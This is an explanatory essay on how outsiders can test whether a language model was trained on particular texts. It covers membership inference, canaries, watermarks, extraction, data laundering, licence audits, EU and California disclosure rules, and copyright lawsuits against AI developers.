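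Taking texts from just before and just after the cutoff reduces the difference in style. But a developer with a cutoff of February 2023 may have copied a particular website in 2022, and then the "before" texts from that site aren't in the data either. The method also can't help an author whose book came out long before the cutoff, such as in 1997.

Another proposal is to compare how well a model predicts a published text with how well it predicts unpublished drafts. Zhang and colleagues object that this comparison is unfair, because publishing a book changes what other people write. In their example, J.K. Rowling picks her hero's name at random from a list that also includes "Leo Osborne", and a developer removes every excerpt of the books from its training data. The model would still predict the text better with "Harry Potter" in it than with "Leo Osborne", because it would have learned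 the name from reviews, fan sites and Wikipedia.

This objection is strongest for famous works. An obscure technical report is seldom quoted or discussed elsewhere, although the tester still can't retrain the model with the report left out. Retraining becomes easier if the developer publishes its data and recipe, because an outsider can then train that version for comparison.

*Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025) instead tries to limit the share of texts in a list that are wrongly identified as training data. This could suit a publisher that wants to know roughly which of its articles a developer used. It would help the novelist less, because their book could be one of the wrongly identified texts.

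### Canaries, watermarks and extraction

Zhang and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence that don't require the missing comparison. A work's author or publisher has to prepare two of them before publishing it.

A canary is a random string that a publisher hides in a text. Suppose a news site gives each article a random nine-digit code in a part of the page that readers don't see. There are a billion possible codes. Later, the tester ranks them by the model's loss and checks where the real one falls. If the developer never used the article, the real code is equally likely to have any rank, whatever else the developer did. The false-positive rate is therefore at most:

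k / number of possible codes

where k is the rank that the tester accepts. If the tester accepts only the lowest 10 million of the billion codes, the rate is at most 1%. The tester can estimate the rank from a sample of codes instead of trying them all.

The guarantee holds only if the publisher picked the code at random and nobody else has used it in their writing. A dishonest publisher could look for a code that the model predicts well and then claim to have used it from the start. A hash commitment made at publication would prevent that. A scraper might also strip out hidden text. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) instead describes canaries that steer the topic of a document, and reports an AUC above 0.86 even when the developer paraphrases everything. But other writers are more likely to write about the same topic than to use the same random code,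 so the guarantee may be harder to apply.

A watermark spreads the signal through the wording. The publisher uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, then has software rewrite the text to slightly favour the green ones. A model trained on enough of this text will favour them too. Zhang and colleagues describe a passage with 28 green tokens where ordinary writing would have about nine. The probability of this happening by chance is about 7 in 100 trillion.

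Researchers have reported detecting watermarks when only 5% of the training text carried one. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, however, 5% would be 750 billion tokens, far more than most publishers have. The method looks more practical for fine-tuning, where the datasets are small. *Leave No TRACE* (2025) detected watermarked data in every fine-tuned model it tested, and raised no false alarms in 12 pairings of models with data they hadn't used. With only 12 such controls, though, a test that gives false alarms 22% of the time would still pass them all about one time in 20.

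*STAMP Your Content* (2025) has writers publish one watermarked rephrasing of each text, keep others private, and later check whether the model favours the published ones. The paper acknowledges that this can't help with text already online, which excludes nearly every book now in a library.

Extraction needs no preparation. The tester gives the model a short prompt and gets back a long passage of the original. Zhang and colleagues estimate the false-positive rate roughly as:

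prompts tried / plausible continuations

If a tester tries 1,000 prompts and a billion continuations are equally plausible, the chance of hitting the real one by luck is about one in a million. Nobody can count plausible continuations exactly, so the tester looks for long, unusual passages. A short passage isn't enough. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) gave a small model the first 25 tokens of documents from its training data. The model reproduced the next 25 exactly for many of them, especially software licences and other boilerplate, which a model could have learned from any of thousands of copies.

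*Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports recovering long parts of copyrighted books from four commercial models. Recovering a long passage is strong evidence that the model was trained on that text, although a much-quoted passage could have come from a source other than the book itself. Failure to extract a book is weak evidence that the developer left it out of the training data. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books from the Books3 dataset and found that most of the models had not memorised most of the books.

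### The OLMo 2 experiment

OLMo 2 1B is a one-billion-parameter language model from the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), a non-profit that publishes its training data, recipes and intermediate checkpoints. This let Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, build the comparison that is missing for commercial models.

AI2 had trained the model on 4 trillion tokens, followed by a final stage of 50 billion. Banaei and colleagues repeated the final stage with a small change:

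1. They collected 7,814 pairs of documents, mostly arXiv papers, Wikipedia pages and posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange. The two documents in a pair had the same kind of source, a similar length and a similar loss under the earlier model.
2. For documents that were meant to be new to the model, they searched 8.3 tebibytes of training data and replaced 156 that shared a run of 40 or more words with it.
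3. They flipped a coin for each pair to decide which document to insert and which to hold out.
4. They put the chosen documents into the training stream in place of other text, which changed 0.135% of the tokens and left everything else in the same order.
5. They compared the result with AI2's own run, which served as a twin that had trained on none of the inserted documents.

The main results, from 4,832 pairs in which a document new to the model was added to the training data once, show that training on a document once leaves a trace. On average, inserting a document made each of its tokens about 2% more probable, relative to its held-out partner. The inserted document gained more probability than its partner in 85.4% of pairs.

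The trace is a poor way to tell whether a particular document was used in training. With the twin as the reference model, the AUC was 0.767. But when the researchers applied a single threshold to all documents, set to wrongly flag 1% of the unused ones, the test detected only 3.8% of the used ones. The average gain was smaller than the ordinary variation between documents, so the scores for used and unused documents overlapped heavily.

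False alarms matter more when few of the suspected items are real cases, as with isotope tests on cotton, and the effect is much stronger here. If a tester checked 100,000 documents and the developer had trained on 200 of them, the test would correctly mark about eight of the 200 and wrongly mark 998 others.

Banaei and colleagues improved the test by adjusting for how noisy each document's score was, which raised the share caught to 8.8%. Setting a separate limit for each type of document instead raised it to 16.5%, and combining the two changes raised it to 31.4%. Most of this improvement came from shorter documents. With separate limits alone, the test caught 52% of StackExchange posts but only 5.5% of full arXiv papers. Setting separate limits also requires unused documents of each type, which a real tester may not have.

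### Why 13 pairs are enough

Evidence about a collection adds up quickly, because random variation tends to cancel while the effect of training doesn't. The number of pairs needed is roughly:

pairs ≈ ((1.645 + 0.842) / d)²

Here d is the average effect divided by its standard deviation, 1.645 is the cut-off that limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detection. In the experiment d was 0.71, so the formula gives 12.3 pairs, and Banaei and colleagues needed 13. When they compared the average score of 20 used documents with that of 20 unused ones, the AUC was 0.990.

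These numbers hold only if the unused documents are comparable to the documents being tested. The inserted text was mostly arXiv papers, and arXiv papers that the researchers never inserted also became more probable, by about 4% per token, which is more than the extra gain from inserting a particular paper. In one check, the researchers compared 13 uninserted arXiv papers with uninserted StackExchange posts, and the test wrongly identified the papers as training data more than 99.9% of the time. A larger collection would not fix this, because every paper in it shifts in the same direction. A physics publisher with badly chosen comparison texts could therefore appear to prove that a developer used its journals when the developer had used only other physics papers.

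The required number of pairs also depends on the reference model:

| Reference model | AUC for one document | Caught at a 1% false-positive rate | Pairs needed for a collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| The twin | 0.767 | 3.8% | 13 |
| A run with the same data in another order | 0.745 | 3.7% | 14 |
| The published checkpoint from before the final stage | 0.603 | 1.3% | 87 |
| None (best score tested) | 0.566 | 1.6% | Not reported |

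The second row shows that an outsider wouldn't need the exact twin. But that run used AI2's own data mixture, and an outsider couldn't reproduce a commercial model's mixture. A tester without a reference model would have done little better than guessing on these pairs.

Text is much easier to detect when the training data contains several copies of it. When Banaei and colleagues inserted arXiv papers several times, the average effect grew almost in proportion to the number of copies. The share of papers detected at a 1% false-positive rate rose from 6% for one copy to 14% for two, 41% for four and 79% for eight. The figures for two or more copies are rough because each comes from only about 100 pairs, so the 1% limit depended on one or two unused papers. Still, a popular article that many websites have copied should be much easier to detect than one that appears only on its publisher's site.

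After this kind of training, commercial developers usually train a model further to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer before they release it. Banaei and colleagues put both their model and the twin through AI2's full post-training recipe, and 89% of the average effect remained. The AUC for a single document fell to 0.697, so post-training weakened the evidence somewhat but didn't remove it.

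The study covers one small model and one stage of its training. Larger models trained for longer may behave differently. Each inserted document started at the beginning of one of the model's reading windows, which probably made it easier to detect. The researchers chose some analyses, including the separate limits and the test on collections, after planning the study. They could also read the probability of every token, whereas many auditors of commercial models see only the output text. *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (2026) calls detection from output text alone underexplored.

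### Data laundering

The tests described so far assume that the tester has the same text the developer used, and even small differences matter. Banaei and colleagues inserted some papers into the training data as LaTeX, the code scientists use for typesetting, and then tested the model on text taken from the PDF versions of the same papers. Only about a third of the effect carried over.

A developer can exploit this through data laundering, which means training on rewritten versions of a source so that the original leaves little trace. Li, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Combating Data Laundering in LLM Training*, had GPT-4o rewrite Wikipedia articles in a lyrical style, then fine-tuned a Llama 2 model on the rewrites. A loss test using the original articles had an AUC of 0.539. When they fine-tuned the model on the originals instead, the AUC was 1.000.

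Neither figure is typical. The researchers trained the model on only 100 texts, 30 times each, which makes the originals far easier to detect than in ordinary training, and the lyrical style was among the most effective disguises. Across the rewriting styles Li and colleagues tried on another model, the loss test averaged about 0.63, and five tests averaged 0.79 on text rewritten as a news report.

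Their remedy is to guess how the developer rewrote the text and then test with similar rewrites. It works in two stages:

1. A second language model, the helper, drafts opening sentences in 23 styles, such as recipe, interview or sermon. The tester sees which styles the suspect model continues most confidently, rewrites all the texts in each of the best five, and keeps the style that best separates the suspected texts from unused ones.
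2. The suspect model continues some of the rewritten openings. The helper compares these continuations with its own rewrites and suggests changes to its instructions, such as adding more imagery. The tester keeps a change only if it improves the separation.

The remedy raised the average AUC of the loss test from about 0.63 to 0.76. At a 1% false-positive rate, the share of used texts that the test caught rose from 5% to about 11% if the true style was on the list of 23, and from none to 7% if it wasn't. The gains were smaller with web pages and online discussions than with Wikipedia articles. Even with the remedy, a tester would still miss about nine in ten used texts at a false-positive rate that a court might consider.

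The method also requires the original texts, a set of similar texts that the developer definitely didn't use, a helper model, and access to the suspect model's token probabilities. Li and colleagues drew the used and unused texts at random from the same pool, so the two sets were comparable. An author outside the experiment would have to find unused texts that are just like the published ones, which is the problem Zhang and colleagues describe.

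Another worry is that a tester who tries many rewrites and chooses the ones that best separate the two groups may choose one that did so by luck. Li and colleagues checked this with a model that had not trained on the texts in any form, and the AUC stayed between 0.44 and 0.50. This is reassuring, but the check covered only two datasets.

*On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (Ertan, Böge and colleagues, 2026) tested more ordinary paraphrases that kept each document's headings and facts. When the researchers fine-tuned a small set of added weights, paraphrasing lowered the average AUC of eight tests from about 0.68 to between 0.56 and 0.60. Also removing names, numbers and dates lowered it to between 0.52 and 0.55. The models fine-tuned on paraphrases answered questions about the material at least as well as those fine-tuned on the originals, so a developer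 would have lost little by rewriting. Fine-tuning all the weights left a clearer trace, with AUCs of 0.7 to 0.8 even after paraphrasing.

Ertan and colleagues conclude that these tests are not enough on their own to settle a copyright dispute. They describe a case with a prosecutor, an accused developer and a judge who can't see the training data. The judge has to set a threshold for the test, but the developer can shift the scores by paraphrasing the text before training. The conclusion seems right for a developer that is trying to hide something, but it is less clear for one that scraped the web and left the text unchanged.

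The accuser can also cheat. *What Really is a Member?* (2025) shows that planting specially written texts in the training data can make a test give the wrong answer. An author who wanted to sue could plant texts that make an unused work look used.

Rewriting also makes it unclear what counts as "using" a text. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) points out that an unused text may overlap heavily with training data, while a lightly edited one may no longer match its original. A customer told that a model was "trained only on licensed text" would probably feel misled if the developer had paraphrased unlicensed articles. Whether the claim is false depends on whether it covers paraphrases of those articles or only their exact wording.

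### Testing for exclusion

A test that finds no sign of a dataset doesn't prove that the developer left it out. In *Detecting Non-Membership in LLM Training Data via Rank Correlations*, Shetty, Haque and colleagues (2026) ran an existing test for detecting whole collections on a model that had trained on five datasets, and it detected only two of them.

A test called PRISM looks for positive evidence that documents were excluded from a model's training data. The same documents tend to be hard for two language models to predict, unless one of the models has trained on them. In one example, two models' difficulty rankings for a set of Wikipedia pages had a correlation of 0.84 when neither model had trained on the pages. After one of them had, the correlation fell to 0.25.

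To apply this, the tester needs a clean model, meaning one known not to have been trained on the dataset, such as a model released before the dataset existed. The tester trains a copy of the clean model on the dataset while also training it to imitate the suspect model. The copy then behaves roughly as the suspect model would if its developer had used the dataset. If the suspect model's ranking agrees more with the clean model's than with the copy's, that is evidence that the suspect model wasn't trained on the dataset.

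PRISM correctly cleared four models on all eight datasets, and it never cleared a fifth model of any dataset that model had trained on. But these results depend on the clean model being large enough. When Shetty and colleagues used clean models with 70 or 160 million parameters, PRISM wrongly cleared the fifth model of three out of four datasets. An auditor who chose too small a clean model could therefore certify a false claim.

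The fifth model had only 410 million parameters and got its extra data in a short additional round of training. PRISM also assumes that the developer used either all of a dataset or none of it, so it can't rule out that a developer took every tenth article. A verifier can use Liu and Sharma's records of a training run to answer questions about individual passages, but only if the developer kept those records.

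A newspaper is in a much better position than a novelist to use these tests. It has thousands of articles, and it could start choosing at random which of two equally good wordings to publish, which would give it fair comparisons later. The novelist has one book, and its length may not help much. When Banaei and colleagues tested long papers, the text after the first 4,096 tokens added almost nothing, because most of the variation was between papers. Unless she can extract long passages from the model, she probably can't show that the developer used her novel.

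A developer's claim to have "trained only on licensed text" is the hardest to support. Neither PRISM nor a search for hashes can support it, because nobody has a list of every unlicensed text. PRISM might support a narrower claim, such as that the developer didn't use a particular newspaper's archive from last year.

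## What audits and lawsuits reveal about training-data records

If testing a model doesn't settle whether a developer used a text, people have to rely on the developer's records. Many of those records start from a licence label that somebody else attached to a dataset, so their accuracy depends on how often such labels are right.

### Tracing the licences of 1,858 datasets

Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Data Provenance Initiative*, audited 1,858 text datasets from 44 popular collections that developers use for fine-tuning. The team included lawyers as well as AI researchers, and traced each licence by hand:

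1. They gathered every licence statement they could find for the dataset, including on GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code, three sites that list or host datasets.
2. They looked for a licence that the dataset's creators had given to the data itself, and ignored licences that covered only the accompanying code.
3. They recorded the type of licence, or "unspecified" if they found none.
4. They noted whether it allowed commercial use. If a dataset had several licences, the strictest one counted.

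They then compared their results with the labels on the three sites:

| Site | Datasets with no licence shown | Datasets labelled for commercial use | Labels the audit confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 72% | 519 | 349 (67%) |
| Hugging Face | 69% | 462 | 176 (38%) |
| Papers with Code | 70% | 351 | 313 (89%) |

A company that filtered Hugging Face for commercially usable data would have got 462 datasets, but the auditors found that only 176 of them allowed commercial use. They could find no licence for 164 of the other 286, and the remaining 122 had licences that ruled out commercial use.

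Mahari and colleagues also report that licence labels were too permissive for 29% of datasets on GitHub, 27% on Hugging Face and 16% on Papers with Code. These figures include restricted datasets for which the site showed no licence, which make up about two-thirds of the GitHub cases. A missing label is less dangerous than a wrong one, because a careful developer will notice that it is missing.

The error rates also depend on a legal judgement. The audit counted OpenAI's terms of use as a non-commercial licence because they forbid using its models' output to build competing models. These terms made up about 12% of all the licences recorded, and lawyers dispute whether they bind someone who didn't generate the text. The most common mistake was that people who uploaded datasets took a licence for the code to be a licence for the data.

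Even a correct label gives only the terms the dataset's creators chose, and they often compiled other people's text. The initiative's *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech and Video* (2024) covered nearly 4,000 datasets. Fewer than a third had restrictive licences, but over 80% of the content came from sources that restricted commercial use.

Permission can also change. The initiative's *Consent in Crisis* (2024) examined 14,000 web domains that feed popular training datasets. Within about a year, websites had barred AI crawlers from more than 28% of the most actively maintained sources in one of these datasets.

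### How one wrong label travels

Suppose a cook publishes recipes on her blog and reserves all rights.

1. Somebody copies the recipes to another site and adds a Creative Commons notice that lets anyone reuse them. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025), in *The Common Pile v0.1*, call this "license laundering".
2. A researcher collects pages that carry such notices. While cleaning the text, the researcher deletes repeated wording, including the notices themselves.
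3. A second researcher merges the result with 50 other datasets and releases the collection under ODC-By, a licence that covers the collection as a whole but not the documents in it.
4. A volunteer uploads a copy to Hugging Face and labels it with the licence of the software that came with it.
5. A developer filters for commercially usable data, downloads the copy, hashes every file, signs the list and trains a model.
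6. The developer publishes a summary that correctly names the collection.

Everyone after the first step may have acted in good faith, and the developer's records would pass every check on the training run. To find the mistake, someone would have to trace the recipes back to the blog, but after the third step there may be no record of which site they came from.

Repackaging can also change a licence that was originally correct. Some licences have a "share-alike" clause, which requires anyone who adapts the data to release the result under the same terms. A collection that combines two datasets with different share-alike licences can't satisfy both. Mahari and colleagues found that compilers frequently replaced such licences with stricter or looser ones.

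### Corpora built only from open text

Some groups have tried segregation by building training sets entirely from public-domain or openly licensed text. Kandpal and colleagues' Common Pile contains about 8 terabytes from 30 sources, including research papers, court decisions, old books, patents and software. They accepted a licence only if it let anyone use, change and share the work for any purpose, which excludes "non-commercial" licences.

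They also left out whole sources if they doubted that the licence information came from the copyright holder. One was OpenAlex, a large catalogue of research papers with known licensing errors. For YouTube, they chose over 2,000 channels by hand. For web pages, they searched 52 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for Creative Commons notices. A notice may apply to only one photograph on a page, so they checked the 1,000 domains with the most text and kept only those whose licence covered all their content. Checking the whole web this way would take a great many people.

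To test the data, Kandpal and colleagues trained Comma, a model with 7 billion parameters, on 1 trillion tokens. On more than half of the benchmarks, it beat models of the same size trained on the same amount of unlicensed text. It did well on academic knowledge and code but worse on everyday common sense, perhaps because few hobby blogs and sports pages have open licences.

The supply of text was a bigger limitation. To train a second model on 2 trillion tokens, the team had to repeat some sources up to 16 times. Qwen3 8B, a similar-sized model trained on 36 trillion tokens, did better on most benchmarks. Open text was enough to match the 2023 models trained on unlicensed text, but the experiment doesn't show that it could support a frontier model.

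Kandpal and colleagues acknowledge that their dataset probably contains some unlicensed text. Copyrighted works reposted under a false open licence are hard to spot, owners may have changed their licences since late 2024, and a public-domain government report may quote a copyrighted book. They don't estimate how much unlicensed text there is, and nobody seems to have audited a random sample. They also note that authors who chose an open licence may never have considered AI training.

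Other "open" corpora have different rules. KL3M excludes share-alike licences, so it consists almost entirely of government documents. Common Corpus, which is nearly as large as the Common Pile, includes data from OpenAlex and doesn't keep the licence of every document. A buyer told that a model was "trained only on open text" would need to ask which rules the developer followed.

### Certified models

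Fairly Trained offers a certificate to distinguish companies that license their training data from those that scrape it. It announced its first nine certified companies in January 2024. It accepts data that the developer owns or has licensed, openly licensed data, and public-domain material. The developer must also check its suppliers' rights and record what data it used for each model. Fairly Trained relies mainly on what the developer submits, as organic certifiers relied on what Randy Constant told them about his corn.

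Adobe's case shows that a carefully licensed collection can still contain material of unclear origin. Adobe promoted its image generator, Firefly, as commercially safe because it was trained mainly on Adobe Stock, a library of work that photographers and artists submit under contract. In April 2024, Bloomberg reported that about 5% of the training images were AI-generated, some of them with Midjourney, a rival that faced lawsuits over its own training data. Adobe had a licence from each contributor who uploaded these images, but no contributor could say whether the licence covered everything that Midjourney had learned from other artists.

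### What the EU and California require

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies to publish a summary of the training content of new general-purpose models. California's AB 2013 has required a similar disclosure for generative AI systems since January 2026. The table draws on the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) and on Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

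| | EU summary | California's AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Products covered | General-purpose models on the EU market; those from before August 2025 have until August 2027 | Generative AI systems open to Californians and released since January 2022 |
| Sources | Names of large public datasets, and the top 10% of scraped domains by amount of content | Sources or owners of the datasets |
| Licensed data | Whether there is any, and in which media | Whether the developer bought or licensed data |
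| Size | One of three ranges for each medium | Number of data points, with estimates allowed for changing datasets |
| Enforcement | The EU's AI Office, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No penalty of its own; the state can probably sue under its unfair competition law |

The EU's version is more detailed, but a developer can follow it exactly and still leave out a lot. The middle size range for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. A public dataset counts as large only if it exceeds 3% of all the public data used in the same medium. If a developer takes 10 trillion tokens from public text datasets, the threshold is 300 billion tokens. Books3, a collection of about 197,000 pirated books, contains roughly 20 billion tokens, assuming 100,000 tokens per book. The developer could therefore cover it in a general description of "other datasets"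 without naming it.

The template asks for the least detail about licensed data, because the copyright holders already know their own contracts. This doesn't help a customer who wants to check the claim "trained only on licensed text", because the developer can complete that part of the form by ticking a few boxes.

The Commission says the AI Office will check whether a company has filled in the template correctly, but not whether it used particular works. For scraped sites that aren't on the list, the Commission recommends that companies answer copyright holders' questions voluntarily.

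### How developers have complied

In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) scored public summaries of AI training data on 242 checks, such as whether the company gave its contact details. In January 2026 they found only four published summaries, plus a similar document from Microsoft, and none from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or Meta. The best came from Apertus, a Swiss public project, and the worst from Microsoft.

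The large companies mostly waited until enforcement was about to begin in August. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, but its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July 2026, three days before the AI Office could start issuing fines. According to the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker run by Blankvoort and Pandit's group in Dublin, 80 summaries now exist and another 46 models appear to need one. Small open projects still get the best grades, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's summaries mostly get a C or C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness.

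The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that no company had named the websites it crawled, although the template asks for them. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is typical. In the space for domain names, OpenAI lists categories such as "legal and government resources", and the only dataset it names is Common Crawl. When asked whether it has licensing agreements with copyright holders, OpenAI added a box marked "other" beside "yes" and "no", and ticked that.

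A high grade doesn't rule out errors either, because the graders work from the published documents and can't see the training data. Pleias, a French company, gets an A and an A+ for the summary of a model family it trained on Common Corpus. The summary may describe that corpus very well, but the licensing errors in OpenAlex would remain.

Disclosures in California have been less detailed. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all of its systems together in five short paragraphs and names no dataset. Johnston, in *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?*, complains that Anthropic seems to have had a chatbot write its disclosure. That may show a lack of effort, though an AI-written summary could still be accurate. Goodwin, in *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), expects other companies to model their disclosures on these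 two.

Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the California law in December 2025. It argues that the law compels speech, is too vague, and takes its trade secrets without compensation. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend enforcement against xAI during the case, and xAI appealed. At the appeal hearing on 18 November, one judge asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not ruled by 28 November, so the duty to publish still applied.

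### Could a reader prove a summary false?

Many statements in these summaries are too vague to be false. For example, OpenAI writes that its measures for removing illegal content "may include" automated filtering, which would be true even if OpenAI filtered nothing.

Some statements are easier to check. OpenAI says its crawler, GPTBot, is designed to respect robots.txt, the file in which a website tells crawlers what they may take. A site owner who blocked GPTBot and then found it taking pages in the server logs would have evidence against that claim. But OpenAI also gets private datasets from third parties that it doesn't name, and the owner's logs wouldn't show whether one of them had passed on a copy of the site.

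Readers can also compare a company's statements with each other. OpenAI's EU summary gives the period of its web crawling as roughly March 2013 to May 2026, but the company was founded in December 2015 and says in its California disclosure that it began collecting data in about 2018. There may be an innocent explanation. For example, 2013 may be the date of the oldest crawl that OpenAI got from someone else. Readers can see that the dates don't match, but not which is wrong or whether they refer to the same thing.

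More specific answers would make checking easier. The AI Accountability Lab points out that most companies name Common Crawl without saying which snapshots they used. If companies named the snapshots, a newspaper could search them for its own articles, though it still wouldn't know whether the developer had filtered those articles out before training.

The novelist's main difficulty is that the companies deny very little. A statistical test or a long extracted passage could contradict a developer's claim that it did not use a particular book, but neither law requires developers to say which books they left out.

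### What came out in court

Lawsuits can produce better evidence, because a court can order a company to hand over internal documents. In 2024 three authors sued Anthropic over its use of their books. Judge William Alsup's June 2025 ruling describes how the company got its copies. In 2021 it downloaded Books3 and at least 5 million files from the pirate site Library Genesis, and in 2022 at least 2 million more from another pirate site. Later it bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw away the originals.

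Alsup ruled that training on the books and scanning purchased copies were fair use, but downloading pirated copies to build a permanent library was not. The result depended on where the copies came from, and evidence of that had to come from Anthropic's emails and download records, because a scan of a purchased novel and a pirated file of it contain the same words.

In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case, without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement pays roughly $3,100 per work, before legal fees, for about 480,000 works. Anthropic had downloaded 7 million files, but many were duplicates and others lacked the required US copyright registration. An author can claim if her book was on the list, without showing that Anthropic trained a model on it.

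The lawyers could draw up such a list because the pirate sites had kept good catalogues. Alsup had refused to include Books3 in the class action, partly because its files didn't identify the books reliably enough. The worst-documented collection therefore carried the least legal risk for the company, which gives developers an incentive to keep poor records.

In 2024 OpenAI let lawyers and experts for The New York Times and other newspapers that were suing it search its training datasets on two virtual machines that it controlled. After they had spent more than 150 hours searching, OpenAI's engineers erased the search results on one machine. OpenAI recovered much of the erased data, but without the folder structure and file names, so the newspapers said they couldn't use it to show where their articles had been. OpenAI denied that it had deleted evidence and blamed a change that the newspapers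 had requested.

The court later also ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations. These can show how often ChatGPT repeats news articles, but they reveal little about how OpenAI got them.

Inspectors also can't search data that has been deleted. In a related case, OpenAI's lawyers acknowledged that the company had deleted two book datasets used to train GPT-3, saying it no longer needed them. A developer that had committed to hashes of those files could at least show whether a surviving copy matched the originals.

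These cases don't represent the whole industry well, because authors sue when they already suspect something. But they do show how little the public summaries contain. The AI Accountability Lab found that none of the summaries mentioned the data sources then at issue in lawsuits.

### Signed labels for data

Standard labels that stay with the data could prevent some of the mistakes in the recipe example. The Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies, published a set of data provenance standards in 2024, and the standards body OASIS has since taken over their development. The standards define machine-readable fields, including where a dataset came from, how it was collected, which licence applies, and where to find records of consent. If every compiler had filled in these fields and passed them on, the volunteer in the fourth step would have had a data licence to copy and less reason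 to guess.

The standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) applies to individual files, mainly photographs, video and audio. A camera or an editing program attaches a record of how it made or changed the file, adds a hash of the content, and signs the result. The record can also state whether the owner wants the file used for AI training.

A valid signature on a record doesn't make the record's statements true. In 2025 a photographer found that Nikon's Z6III camera would put a valid signature on a picture taken with a different camera if the user included that picture in a multiple exposure. Nikon suspended the signing service and revoked the certificates it had issued.

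Labels are also easy to lose. A screenshot doesn't keep the signed record, and neither does plain text extracted from a web page for training. A developer therefore can't tell from a missing label whether it may use the file.

The cook's signature on her own recipes would be much better evidence than a dataset compiler's, but the developer would need a reliable way to know which signing key was hers. Identifying a large publisher's key is fairly easy, but doing so for millions of bloggers would require a registry that doesn't exist yet.

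### The case for disclosing less

Developers' main argument is that their choice of data is a trade secret. In its lawsuit, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), xAI calls its datasets "valuable precisely because they are not public". It adds that rivals could learn what to collect from even a partial list of sources. This is plausible, since Kandpal and colleagues found that the choice of dataset made a large difference to otherwise identical models.

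The judge accepted that a dataset could be a trade secret but found xAI's evidence too general. Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* adds that OpenAI and Anthropic had complied without apparent difficulty. But OpenAI disclosed so little that it revealed no secrets, so its example doesn't show that a useful disclosure would be harmless.

Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026), in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, compare the California disclosure to an ingredient label, which tells shoppers what is in a product without giving away the recipe. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) similarly argues that users need such information to make informed choices. The comparison fits the law's aims better than its results so far, because the disclosures have described training data only in broad categories.

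The scale of training data is a better argument against listing every work than against listing sources. Establishing who owns each of billions of documents would be very expensive, and nobody could read the full list, although software could search it for one author's books. But a crawler has to track which domains it visits, so a company can list those with little extra work. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Urges California Lawmakers To Drop Copyright Transparency* (2025) reports that OpenAI opposed a proposal to make developers tell copyright holders whether their works were in the training data. Its representative pointed instead to the company's growing cooperation with publishers, which does little to help an author who has no contract.

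Security is the least discussed of the three arguments, but there is some evidence for it. Carlini and colleagues showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) that for $60 they could have bought enough expired web domains to control 0.01% of the images in a popular public dataset. This was possible because the dataset was a public list of web addresses, and each developer downloaded the images afresh. A list of domains published after training can't be used to attack that model, but it could help someone target the next one. Recording a hash of each file would let developers reject files that had changed since the list was made, but it wouldn't protect them from files that were harmful from the start.

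A developer with real secrets could show its full records to an independent auditor and publish only the auditor's findings. Outsiders would then have to trust the auditor. The New York Times case suggests that the auditor should keep its own copy of whatever it finds.
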